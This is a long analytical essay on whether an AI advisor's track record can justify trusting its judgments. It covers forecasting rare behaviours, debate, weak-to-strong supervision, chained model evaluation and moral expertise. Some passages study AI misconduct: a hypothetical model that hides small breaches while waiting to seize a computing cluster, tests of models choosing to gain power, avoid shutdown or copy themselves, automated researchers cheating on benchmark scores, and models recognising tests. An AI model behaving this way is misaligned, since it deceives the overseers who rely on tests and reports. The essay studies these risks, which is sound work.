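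The best remedy is a second argument that does not depend on the first. The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's more powerful machine near Geneva, gave three arguments that black holes would not be a danger. They should evaporate at once. If they did not, they would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, which they would have to do to be dangerous. If that was wrong too, natural collisions would have produced similar black holes, and these would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a contributor to the analysis spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. No track record of human reasoning could support a number that small, but three separate arguments do support a much smaller risk than one. If the laboratory had two arguments for the new model, each with a 1 in 200 chance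 of error, the chance that both were wrong would be 1 in 40,000, and the overall risk would fall to about 1 in 800,000. This works only if the arguments do not share an assumption that would invalidate both if it were false.

### From lesser events to worse ones

Ord and colleagues also suggest checking whether a theory of rare disasters correctly predicts smaller, more common ones. If it does, developers can count the small events and extrapolate. In reply to the RAND report, the safety engineer Peter Bishop proposed this for driverless cars (Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*). Seat belts and air bags stop many crashes from becoming fatal, and driverless cars will still have them, so testers could count crashes instead of deaths. About a million miles of driving would then be enough.

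Crash counts give results quickly. An independent study found that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). That is about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 203, a difference far too large to be chance. Deaths may not fall by as much if Waymo's crashes differ in kind from those of human drivers. A cyberattack that sent a whole fleet through red lights could kill many people without any earlier rise in minor crashes.

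*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to extrapolate from an AI model's behaviour in tests to its behaviour in use. A developer may test a model on a thousand requests and then let it answer billions. Some requests that cause terrible behaviour will be too rare to turn up in the test but common enough to turn up in use, a problem that Clymer and colleagues call black swans. Counting failures doesn't help if the test produces none. Jones and colleagues instead measured how likely the model was to give a harmful answer to each request, which they call the elicitation probability. A request that the model nearly always refuses might still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000. In most of their experiments, they could compute this from the probabilities that the model gives to each successive word of a particular harmful answer,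 without waiting for the answer to appear.

They converted each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and took the ten highest scores in the test. They then fitted a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of the share of requests that scored at least as high. Extending the line gives a forecast for the worst request in a much larger set. Each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −log p for the worst one by the same fraction. For example, if the worst of 100 requests has a probability of 1 in 1,000,000 and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the number of zeros has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. Cutting it by a third twice more gives about 1 in 460 for the worst of 10,000 requests and 1 in 60 for 100,000.

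Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. When they forecast the risk from the single worst request, across a wider range of test sizes, 72% were within a factor of ten. Those forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, so some must have missed by much more. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates matter for safety because they could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

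They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet various standing instructions, followed by multiple-choice questions in which one option was to gain power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. On average, the forecast of the highest probability of choosing the bad option was off by only 0.05. But a developer would most need a forecast for questions where no instruction in the test had made the bad option more likely than not. On those questions, the average error was 0.14, not much better than the simpler method's 0.18.

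The sets of requests in these experiments were at most a thousand times the size of the test. Jones and colleagues think the method could work for larger sets, but simulating billions of requests to check it would be too expensive. They also assume that requests in real use come from the same distribution as those in the test, although real attackers change their requests when the first ones fail.

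### A model that waits for its chance

All these extrapolations assume that the same mechanism produces the lesser events and the catastrophe. This is reasonable for a model that sometimes complies with a harmful request, since a slightly more persuasive request probably works in much the same way. The assumption fails for a model that misbehaves only when it is likely to succeed.

Suppose the new model would seize control of the cluster whenever it thought its chance of success was above 90%, and that such an opportunity comes up in 1 of 50,000 tasks. If the laboratory tests the model on 1,000 tasks drawn at random from real use, there is a 98% chance that none of them offers the opportunity. The ten highest scores would then come from something else, such as confusion about the permission rules. A line through those scores might correctly forecast that, across 100,000 tasks, the chance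 of confusion causing a serious breach is at most 1 in 60 on any single task. But about two of those tasks would offer the opportunity to seize control, and in each of them the chance of misbehaviour would be close to 1.

The test tasks come from the same distribution as the real ones, so the method's main assumption about the data holds. The forecast fails because the worst cases have a different cause from the minor incidents and do not lie on the line. The minor incidents could even be misleading. A model waiting for a good opportunity has a reason to avoid small breaches that would attract attention, so it could have a cleaner record than a harmless but careless model.

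By the rule of three, a larger test would need about 150,000 tasks for a 95% chance of including at least one real opportunity, and the laboratory would then be running the risk it wanted to measure. It could instead build opportunities into the sealed copy of the cluster, vary the apparent chance of success from 1% to 99%, and see whether misbehaviour rises gradually or jumps. A jump would show that the forecast from minor incidents was worthless. A gradual rise would support the forecast, provided that the model treated the opportunities in the copy as real.

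## Answers that no evaluator can judge

The laboratory's staff could read every page of their advisor's long argument this month, but more time or more cases would not help them much because none of them can tell whether an argument of that kind is sound. People can check an answer by its results, its content or the process that produced it. When the content is too difficult to judge, the value of a track record depends on which of the other checks still works.

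### Results, content and process

People can check an answer by its results without understanding it. Chess programs have been far stronger than any human for about twenty years. A grandmaster often can't explain why a program moves a particular rook, but anyone can see that the program wins. The rules determine who has won, a game ends within hours, and a lost game hurts nobody.

Checking by content means examining the answer itself, and in mathematics a computer can now do much of this. Suppose an AI system settles a famous conjecture with a proof too long for anyone to follow. If the proof is written in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every step, mathematicians could still rely on it after confirming that the definitions and the final statement mean what they should.

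Most safety claims have no such checker. To prove that the new model will not cause a catastrophe at this company, someone would first have to define "catastrophe" exactly, and everything there that the model could affect. Engineers can do this for a small program that controls access to the cluster, but nobody knows how to do it for the company. Carlsmith attributes much of the success of the sciences to experiments and formal methods, and says evaluation is harder where either is scarce. For example, economists often cannot run controlled experiments, and neuroscientists have limited access to the brain. A safety argument for a very capable model tends to lack both experiments and formal methods at the points that matter most.

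An evaluator who cannot judge an answer directly can still judge the process that produced it. Carlsmith gives the example of a string theory textbook. A reader who cannot follow the physics may still trust the book because of what they know about the professors who wrote it. Most real evaluations consider both the output and the process, and when we read a colleague's work we usually have good evidence that the colleague was trying to get it right. Carlsmith notes that this evidence is harder to get for AI systems, so more depends on reading what they produce.

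### When checking is easier than producing

Finding by hand that 8,051 is 83 times 97 takes a while, but anyone can confirm it in a minute. Checking an answer is easier than producing it when a small piece of evidence settles the matter. A reported flaw in an argument can often be checked this way, but a report that the argument has no flaws cannot.

Conceptual work is especially slow to check. In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt argues that people may need several years, or at least many months, to review a project worth several years of such work, because judging it requires so much context. If review takes half as long as the work, a reviewer will need about two years to check what AI systems running at 50 times human speed produce in a month. In those two years, the systems could do another century of work. A larger team would help if the work came in separate parts, but every reviewer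 of a single long argument may have to learn the same background. Greenblatt is unsure that better tools will greatly speed up human review in every field that matters. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a similar bottleneck across science and says the most urgent question for policymakers and funders is how to validate a coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

Bowkis and colleagues at the AI Security Institute give two reasons why reviewers may do worse with AI research than with human research, even when they have enough time. The first is that AI systems may make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for. For example, models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a model might be able to tell from style alone that it is taking a safety test written by an AI agent. A reviewer could read every line of the test and miss this problem, even if it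 would be easy to correct once known.

The other reason is that people may be unable to follow the argument at all. An AI system might rely on a rule of thumb that it learned from patterns across vast amounts of data, with no chain of reasoning it could show anyone. Such a rule could be very reliable. People could test a rule about chess by watching the games, but for a claim about a catastrophe they would have to either trust the rule or ignore it.

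### Research with and without a score

AI systems can already do useful safety research when a computer can score the results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 ten known problems to fix, including deception, excessive agreement with users and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five automated researchers worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods and tried each one on a small model for about 30 minutes.

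Chen and colleagues measured progress on each problem with three to five public benchmarks. The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the training had closed, so a model that went from 40% to 70% had closed half the gap. They combined these scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so a method could not succeed by improving only the easiest one.

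For all ten problems, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the AI researchers had never seen. This check mattered because the improvement did not carry over in a separate run that optimised only one benchmark. On the seven problems for which experienced human researchers submitted ideas, the best AI method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the AI systems because they could test and revise about 150 methods, while the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result. Chen and colleagues also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly reruns of an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance.

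This is good evidence that AI systems can reduce failures people already know how to measure. But people chose the problems and validated the benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues warn that the results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

AI agents have done much worse at research when they had no score to optimise. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two AI papers not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when tables of data differ from those a model was built for. The agents had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would for a leading conference. They gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

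The agents did all the engineering without human help, but their judgment was poor. One planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would, which one of the human authors called "a huge leap". The human authors knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and two papers are a very small sample. However, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with it.

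The agents also consulted AI reviewers. One recommended accepting early drafts. Another rejected every draft over fifteen rounds of revision and named many of the faults that the human authors later found. Its verdicts were correct because both papers deserved rejection, but a reviewer that rejected everything would have reached the same verdicts. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot distinguish such a reviewer from one that can recognize a bad paper.

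Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, grades models on its own work by the standard it applies to its staff, and newer models still fall short. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a round in which Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. According to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the leaders averaged 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a test of those two models and four others, and none of the six met Epoch's standard for employees.

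The two models that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities were among those that fell short, so a top ranking does not guarantee work of that standard. According to Hong and colleagues, one reason benchmark scores can mislead is that benchmarks often cover only tasks that are easy to grade.

### Weak teachers and strong students

If nobody can grade a strong model's answers accurately, developers might train it on the judgments of someone less able and hope that it surpasses its teacher. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea with a small model in the role of the human. They trained a strong model on the weak model's answers, and compared it with the same strong model trained on correct answers. Their measure of success, the performance gap recovered, is

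(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the accuracy of the strong model trained on correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 75% of the gap. A student can beat its teacher because it already knows a good deal about the subject, and the teacher's answers mainly show it which task to do. With a teacher at the level of GPT-2, the best method brought GPT-4 close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. That was far better than the teacher but well short of what GPT-4 could do.

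By 2026, AI systems were doing this research themselves. Kirgis and colleagues list an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which parallel agents looked for better ways to train a strong model with a weak one, and did better than a limited human comparison. In an experiment closer to real use, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 prepare training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% in simulated conversations that tested for all ten problems. The Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released, after its full alignment training, scored 72%. The result is encouraging, but the teacher was barely weaker than the student (156 against 158 on Epoch's index), and the early version had already had some alignment training.

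The main objection is that researchers need the correct answers to calculate the ceiling. They can show that a strong student surpasses a weak teacher on questions they can score, but they have to assume that it does so on the rest. Human teachers may also make different mistakes than small models do. If people are consistently wrong about something, a strong student can learn the mistake along with the task.

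### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue about an answer and a human judge decides which has the better case. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) explains how this could help people judge work they could not assess unaided. The debaters break the answer into smaller claims, argue over one of them, break that one down further, and continue until they reach a claim the judge can assess.

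If each claim rests on five others and the debaters go down six levels, a complete check would cover 15,625 final claims. A single debate reaches only one of them, but it can still be informative, much as one game of Go is evidence of who plays better. An opponent will challenge the weakest claim, so a debater does best by making none that are weak. Developers would train both systems by rewarding the winner, which should make honesty the best strategy.

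One known problem is the obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can find in a reasonable time. Buhl and colleagues rely on a newer format in which one system proposes supporting claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. They expect this to make obfuscated arguments a losing strategy. But the format produces no answer when small changes in those estimates would change the conclusion.

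According to the debate safety case sketch, no one can yet build a strong safety argument on debate. In experiments up to 2025, debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but not when both had nearly the same information. The laboratory is in the latter position, since it has every page that its advisor has and lacks only the ability to judge them. The sketch also concerns a research agent in a sealed data centre, where developers keep retraining the agent and a few wrong answers do little harm, whereas a single wrong answer about giving the new model full credentials could be catastrophic.

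The main objection is that everything still depends on human judgment of the final claims. Buhl and colleagues warn that a term could change meaning between parts of an argument. For example, "safe" might mean "passed the tests" in one claim and "will not cause a catastrophe" in the next. A judge who sees only one final claim could correctly approve it without noticing the switch. Some final claims will also remain hard to judge, such as how well the results of an experiment on one model apply to another.

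Bowkis and colleagues add that existing methods have no good way to recombine claims whose errors are related. Suppose ten studies indicate that the new model is not scheming, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about 1 in 10 million. But if they all rely on a theory that has a 5% chance of being wrong, and all mislead if it is wrong, the chance is at least 5%. A judge who assessed the studies one at a time could get each 20% figure right and still be far too confident in the conclusion.

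Carlsmith illustrates the general worry by imagining a huge team of people who do small paid tasks online trying to assess new research in string theory. Dividing up the work and listening to AI debates probably wouldn't help them much. But Carlsmith thinks it should be substantially easier for experts to assess AI research at their own level, and that may be all developers need for a while.

### Bootstrapping through successive models

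Developers could also try to keep the evaluator nearly as capable as the AI whose answers it judges. Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan in which people first establish that one AI agent is not scheming. That agent then helps them make and assess a slightly more capable successor, which helps with the next, and people hand over more of the work each time.

Sonnet's training of the early Opus is the closest thing to a test of one such step. It tested whether a model could improve a more capable one, but not whether the weaker model could judge the stronger one's safety, because Chen and colleagues had already decided how to score the result.

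The main objection is that errors can pass down the chain. If each assessment has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that 20 in a row are correct is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. A shared blind spot could be worse, because an agent that has one will also overlook it in its successor. Bowkis and colleagues worry that the agents will produce a convincing assessment with an error that nobody detects. They worry less that the agents will find no way to make the next model safe, because people would then know that the plan had failed and could stop.

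Greenblatt replies that errors may shrink from one generation to the next. If the first agents are good enough, they will make their successors wiser and more trustworthy than themselves, a condition the Redwood Research post calls the "Basin of Good Deference". A longer chain would be safer if each generation halved the faults it inherited, but if each made them 10% worse, they would be nearly seven times as bad after 20 generations.

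Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, and guesses that AI systems with a good start would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with only small or moderate lead time, such as a month. But he acknowledges that nobody knows how good the start has to be. Improving the next generation's judgment is open-ended work that people cannot check effectively, so they may be unable to tell whether the faults are shrinking or growing.

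Carlsmith recommends first automating the research that experiments can check, then using it to test debate, study how models generalise and examine what happens inside them. Only then would developers rely heavily on AI for conceptual research. This order seems sensible and fits the results from 2026, when automated researchers did well on the ten measurable problems and badly on the two open questions. Developers still have to find out whether success with research that experiments can check will produce good enough evaluators for conceptual research.

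### A record that stops at the evaluator's limit

Suppose the laboratory's experts can reliably assess arguments of up to 50 pages, and the advisor has been right about every one they scored. An advisor as able as the experts would have this record, and so would a far more able one. The record is therefore good evidence that the advisor matches the experts, but it does not show that the advisor is reliable on a 3,000-page argument, which the experts cannot assess. Chess programs do not have this problem because they can play each other, and the results continued to separate strong programs from stronger ones long after humans could no longer grade the moves.

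The advisor's accuracy at each argument length is more useful than its overall accuracy. If accuracy falls from 99% on 10-page arguments to 90% on 50-page ones, the laboratory should expect it to be lower on longer ones. If accuracy stays level, relying on the advisor for 100-page arguments seems reasonable, but relying on it for 3,000-page ones would mean extrapolating to arguments 60 times as long as the longest in its record.

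The laboratory can run one kind of test beyond its experts' limit. An engineer who can't assess the whole of a 3,000-page argument can still plant a flaw in it and check whether the advisor finds it. Suppose the advisor finds 95% of such flaws. Before the advisor reads the real argument, the laboratory estimates a 30% chance that it contains a flaw of the kinds engineers plant, and a separate 10% chance that it contains one of a kind they would never think of.

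If the advisor finds no flaw, the 30% falls to about 2%. The 10% stays the same unless the laboratory has another reason to think the advisor would find those flaws too. The overall chance of a flaw falls from 37% to about 12%. This large improvement justifies relying on the advisor to catch familiar mistakes, even in arguments that nobody else can assess. But 12% is far too high to support a claim that the risk is below 1 in 10,000.

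More tests of the same kind could remove most of the remaining 2% but none of the 10%. To reduce the 10%, the laboratory would need evidence about how the advisor reaches its verdicts, or an argument short enough for its experts to assess. Bowkis and colleagues propose having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and scoring those studies by how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. A high score would show that the condensed version was faithful to the research, but an error shared by all the original studies would probably survive. The laboratory could also accept an argument for a narrower claim, such as that the model can safely control one machine for a week, which might fit into 50 pages.

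## Questions that turn on values

Even if a laboratory knew the exact yearly risk of catastrophe from its new model, later events could not show whether the risk was worth taking. If the risk were 1 in 10,000, the year would probably pass without a catastrophe whether or not taking it was justified.

### Where values enter a safety judgment

Values also affect the risk estimate, because someone has to decide what counts as a catastrophe. The advisor could be right to put the yearly risk at 1 in 10,000 if the word covers only events that kill at least 1,000 people, and at 1 in 300 if it also covers the permanent exposure of millions of medical records.

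People also have to decide whose interests count. Suppose the model would speed up medical research enough to save 2,000 lives in a year, but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that would kill 5 million people, which is 500 deaths on average. Using the model would then be expected to save more lives than it took. But the people at risk might live in countries that nobody consulted, and the people saved might mostly be those who can afford new drugs. Someone who cares about consent or fairness could therefore oppose using the model even if they accepted all of these figures.

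The laboratory must also judge how much evidence is enough. Philosophers have argued since at least the 1950s about whether this is a purely scientific question.

### The cost of being wrong

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that scientists make value judgments even in the most technical part of their work. Their job includes accepting and rejecting hypotheses, and since evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, they have to decide when it is strong enough. That decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they had not insisted on being surer.

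A short calculation shows how the cost of a mistake sets the standard of evidence. Let p be the probability that the model is safe, B the benefit of approving it if it is safe, and C the harm of approving it if it is not. If refusing has a value of zero, approval is better on average when

pB > (1 − p)C, which means p > C / (B + C).

The laboratory needs to be more than 90% sure if the harm is 9 times the benefit, and more than 99.99% sure if the harm is 9,999 times the benefit. Two people who both put p at 99% could therefore disagree about approval just because they weigh the harm differently.

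Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, used the same kind of calculation to reach a different conclusion. A batch of polio vaccine might be safe enough to give to a pet monkey but not to a child, so a scientist who accepts or rejects the claim that the batch is free of live virus cannot serve both the vet and the doctor. Jeffrey thought the scientist should tell both how probable the claim is and let each decide what to do.

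Rudner had anticipated this proposal. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 99% has to accept the hypothesis that it is 99%, which requires the same kind of value judgment. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view. He also conceded that his account looks nothing like ordinary science, since physics books list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving them a probability.

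An AI advisor could follow Jeffrey's proposal more easily than a scientist in 1956 could, because it can assign a probability to each of thousands of claims and revise them all when the evidence changes. Developers can check how well calibrated those probabilities are on questions with known answers.

Isaac Levi later answered Rudner by distinguishing between accepting a hypothesis and acting on it, so that a scientist could believe a hypothesis by scientific standards regardless of how other people used it. This distinction is little help to the laboratory, which has to act. Heather Douglas revived Rudner's argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), which uses Carl Hempel's term "inductive risk" for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Using research on the toxic chemical dioxin, Douglas argued that the consequences of error matter well before scientists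 decide whether to accept a hypothesis, including when they classify their data.

The laboratory would face this problem if it reviewed 2,000 transcripts of the model at work and found 20 clear violations of the rules and 40 ambiguous cases. The violation rate is 3% if the laboratory counts the ambiguous cases as violations and 1% if it doesn't. Which figure it uses may depend on whether it thinks a missed violation is worse than a false alarm. The advisor can report both figures, which works well for one choice, but an argument of several thousand pages may contain hundreds of such choices, and the advisor cannot present every combination.

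### Three reasons for a missing answer key

Sometimes a question has no answer key only because people disagree about which standard to use. The laboratory's board could vote for a standard, and anyone could then score the advisor's answers against it. The scores would show how well the advisor applies that standard, but not whether the board chose a good one.

There may also be no fact to find. *Moral Epistemology*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes two ways this might explain deep moral disagreement. There might be no moral facts, only clashing sensibilities, in which case the advisor could not be accurate on moral questions, however accurate it was on others. Or moral facts might hold only relative to a social group. The advisor could then be right for one society and wrong for another, and the laboratory would have to say which society's morality it wanted.

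Or there may be a fact that nobody can establish without relying on the judgments in dispute. The advisor could then be extremely accurate without anyone being able to show it. This possibility is the most frustrating one for a laboratory that wants to use a track record, and it is the one the philosopher Sarah McGrath has examined most closely.

### Weather forecasters and moral experts

In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), McGrath presents a puzzle for moral realists, who believe that moral questions have correct answers that do not depend on what anyone thinks. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* sets out the argument in three premises and a conclusion:

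1. If moral realism is true, there are moral experts.
2. If there are moral experts, deferring to them should not seem suspicious.
3. Deferring to someone about morality does seem suspicious.
4. Therefore, moral realism is false.

The first premise is plausible because some people should be better than others at discovering facts that are not obvious. In support of the second, nobody objects when a person takes a geographer's word that Tartu is in Estonia. McGrath illustrated the third in *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast. A man thinks eating meat is fine, but he has become a vegetarian, and the only reason he can give is that his wife told him meat is wrong. This seems odd, but it would not seem odd if he had turned left because his wife has a better sense of direction.

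The third premise covers only what McGrath calls pure moral deference, where the other person knows no more of the facts than we do and is thinking no more clearly. If we believe a history professor about which Nazi was the worst, we are relying on the professor's knowledge of what each of them did. Much of what the laboratory wants from its advisor is of this less suspicious kind, since the advisor may know more about what the new model would do.

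McGrath wanted to show how difficult the puzzle is, not to refute realism. She thinks moral experts can exist and that we could gain knowledge by deferring to them, but that we have trouble identifying them. If a weather app predicts rain within 30 minutes, we can go outside and see. We have no similar way to find out whether Peter Singer, a utilitarian, or Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, is the more reliable guide to ethics. We would have to use our own moral judgment, which is not an independent check. Even a prediction of an eclipse more than a century away, Goldman's example, can be checked by observation when the day comes, but a dispute between Singer and Korsgaard never can.

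Pierson and Gibert pointed out that people with a terrible sense of direction can still recognise a good navigator, but people with poor moral judgment will tend to choose moral experts who share it. This means the people best able to identify a moral expert are those who least need one.

### Substitutes for an independent check

McGrath described the difference between morality and other subjects as one of degree. Social unrest, for example, is some evidence that a society is unjust. We can also get evidence about a moral advisor in several other ways, though some are better for exposing a bad advisor than for identifying a good one.

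People could test the advisor on clear cases. If it approves of torturing babies for fun, they should not ask it about harder ones. However, a utilitarian and a Kantian would both pass this test and still disagree about hard cases, so passing it does not show which of them to follow.

They could also look for inconsistency. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* reviews experiments on whether irrelevant factors, such as the order of the dilemmas or unrelated feelings of disgust, change people's moral judgments, and finds some, but not strong, evidence that they do. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, cite work by Shaw and colleagues in which incidental emotional context shifted language models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. An advisor that accepts a risk in one wording and rejects it in another is unreliable whichever answer is right.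 But consistent judgments can still be wrong. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, concedes that defenders of slavery could probably have made their position logically consistent.

The quality of the advisor's reasoning is also evidence. Singer proposed that moral experts are people who reason logically, understand moral concepts and the main theories, know the relevant facts, and have time to think. McGrath objected that undergraduates who paid attention in an introductory course would qualify. Philosophy professors meet the criteria far better, but they still disagree, so some of them must be wrong.

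Sherman replies to McGrath that we can often tell who is less reliable even if we cannot identify an expert. False beliefs, bad arguments and bias distort moral judgments as they distort other judgments. Abolitionists had good reason to discount the views of people who made money from the slave trade. Likewise, the laboratory's managers would profit from approving the new model, so they should expect others to discount their opinion that the risk is worth taking. The same applies to the opinion of an advisor that learned its values from those managers' ratings.

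The closest substitute for a track record is how often people later come to agree with the advisor. McGrath suggests that if I have often disagreed with you about moral questions and have usually come to agree with you after further reflection, it may be reasonable for me to trust you on the next one. She mentions Jeremy Bentham, who was ahead of his time on the treatment of animals, and John Stuart Mill, who was ahead of his on the position of women. Both were utilitarians, and McGrath accepts that such a record would count in favour of their theory, although a fair comparison would include the records of its rivals. Philosophers' records are mixed. In *Should You Defer to Ethical Experts?*, Schwitzgebel (2019) points to Aristotle's defence of slavery and the consensus among philosophers in favour of the First World War.

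People might come to agree with an AI advisor because it is persuasive rather than because it is right. The laboratory could reduce this problem by sealing the advisor's answers to 40 disputed questions and asking a group of people to study the questions for six months without seeing the answers. If the group changed its mind on 20 questions and moved towards the sealed answer on 17 of them, that would be fairly good evidence that the advisor can predict where careful reflection leads. It would be evidence of moral accuracy only if careful reflection tends to lead people towards the truth.

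### What tests of AI moral judgment score

Most recent tests of AI systems on disputed moral questions measure some kind of agreement with people. None of them measure correctness, because researchers have no correct answers to compare with. Zhu and Lazar mention a 2025 study by Dillion and colleagues in which a language model rivalled an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise, meaning how expert it seemed to people.

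*MoReBench* (2025) scores a model's reasoning about moral dilemmas against criteria that experts think a good answer should meet. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that MoReBench has 1,000 dilemmas and 23,018 criteria. Two human experts who independently judged whether answers met the criteria agreed closely (a kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). People can therefore apply the criteria in much the same way, but this agreement does not show that the criteria are the right ones.

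Zhu and Lazar think the benchmark's results made models look worse than they are. When three leading models answered dilemmas freely, they earned 68% to 72% of the available marks. When the models listed what a good answer should include, they covered 84% to 89% of the content of the human-written lists. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the human lists broke the benchmark's own rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting those lists to follow the rule raised the models' scores on the same answers by an average of 18.4 points.

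The study is good evidence that models know which considerations people find morally relevant. But lists written by much smaller models captured 81% to 86% of the human content, and one of these models, with 8 billion parameters, did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Listing relevant considerations therefore seems fairly easy. The laboratory needs an advisor that can weigh them against each other, and Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that writing a list is a different task from organising a reasonable answer.

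Other researchers score arguments instead of conclusions, which is a sensible approach to the questions Carlsmith calls conceptual, those that people can only think and argue about. For *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) collected 951 critiques of positions in fields such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety, and had experts rate how well each critique worked. They argue that people who disagree about a conclusion can often agree about whether an objection is good.

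One of their examples is an argument that claims to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. The argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique's objection is that the premise about what Dahlia believes already contains an "ought". Three experts rated the strength of this objection between 0 and 0.1 out of 1, because a report of someone's moral belief is a fact about that person. The problem is instead the premise that all her beliefs are true, since those include her moral beliefs. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, rated the objection 0.9.

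More capable models generally did better on this dataset, though extra reasoning did not usually help. But the scores measure agreement with particular people, mostly Emery Cooper, who rated 946 of the 951 critiques. Cooper and colleagues also warn that a model could score well by recognising style, since AI systems wrote a disproportionate share of the weak critiques.

AI judges can be too generous with philosophical arguments. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models look for counterexamples to definitions of 20 concepts and then repair the definitions. A language model judge accepted about twice as many of the counterexamples as human experts did. Further rounds made the definitions longer but no more accurate.

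Coherence is even harder to interpret than agreement. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) describes a test in which a model must defend its position under questioning. The test records whether the position stays stable but leaves this out of the quality score, because it can be right to change one's mind in response to a new consideration. Training for firm answers also has problems, as *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports that models became decisive but easily swayed after training on moral arguments they had rated themselves.

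### Separating facts from values

Jeffrey's proposal suggests a division of labour in which the advisor estimates the risk and people decide whether to accept it. Redwood Research envisions a similar division on a larger scale, in which humans would keep control of long-run decisions that depend heavily on values, such as how to govern the Earth, even after handing nearly all other work to AI systems.

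This could work fairly well for the laboratory's decision if, before seeing any estimates, the board and its regulator listed the outcomes they want to avoid, said whose consent they need, and set a limit on the probability of each outcome. The advisor would then estimate those probabilities, giving a range wherever an estimate depends on a debatable choice. Setting the limits in advance would make it harder for the board to adjust them to get the answer it wants.

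Schwitzgebel's essay contains a good argument against keeping the value judgment for people. An archer in a contest should refuse a coach's help, because the contest tests the archer's own skill, but a hunter who needs dinner should take any help available. Schwitzgebel thinks ethics is more like hunting. If the advisor's moral judgment is better than the board's, insisting that the board decide will sometimes lead to worse decisions. But a hunter can learn which coaches to trust by seeing whether the arrow hits, and the laboratory has no comparable way to learn that its advisor's moral judgment is better. The people who would bear the risk may also have a right to a say in the decision, however good the advisor is.

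Facts and values are much harder to separate when the advisor has to act. Ryan Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research mentions that AI systems could gain time for safety work by advocating for policy. Suppose the laboratory asks its advisor to persuade a legislature to delay more powerful models by a year. The advisor has to answer factual questions, such as how much the delay would reduce the risk and which arguments would persuade the legislators. It also has to decide whether to mention the patients who would wait longer for new drugs, and whether to play on a legislator's fear of losing an election. Each of these decisions depends partly on values, and nobody at the laboratory could review thousands of them.

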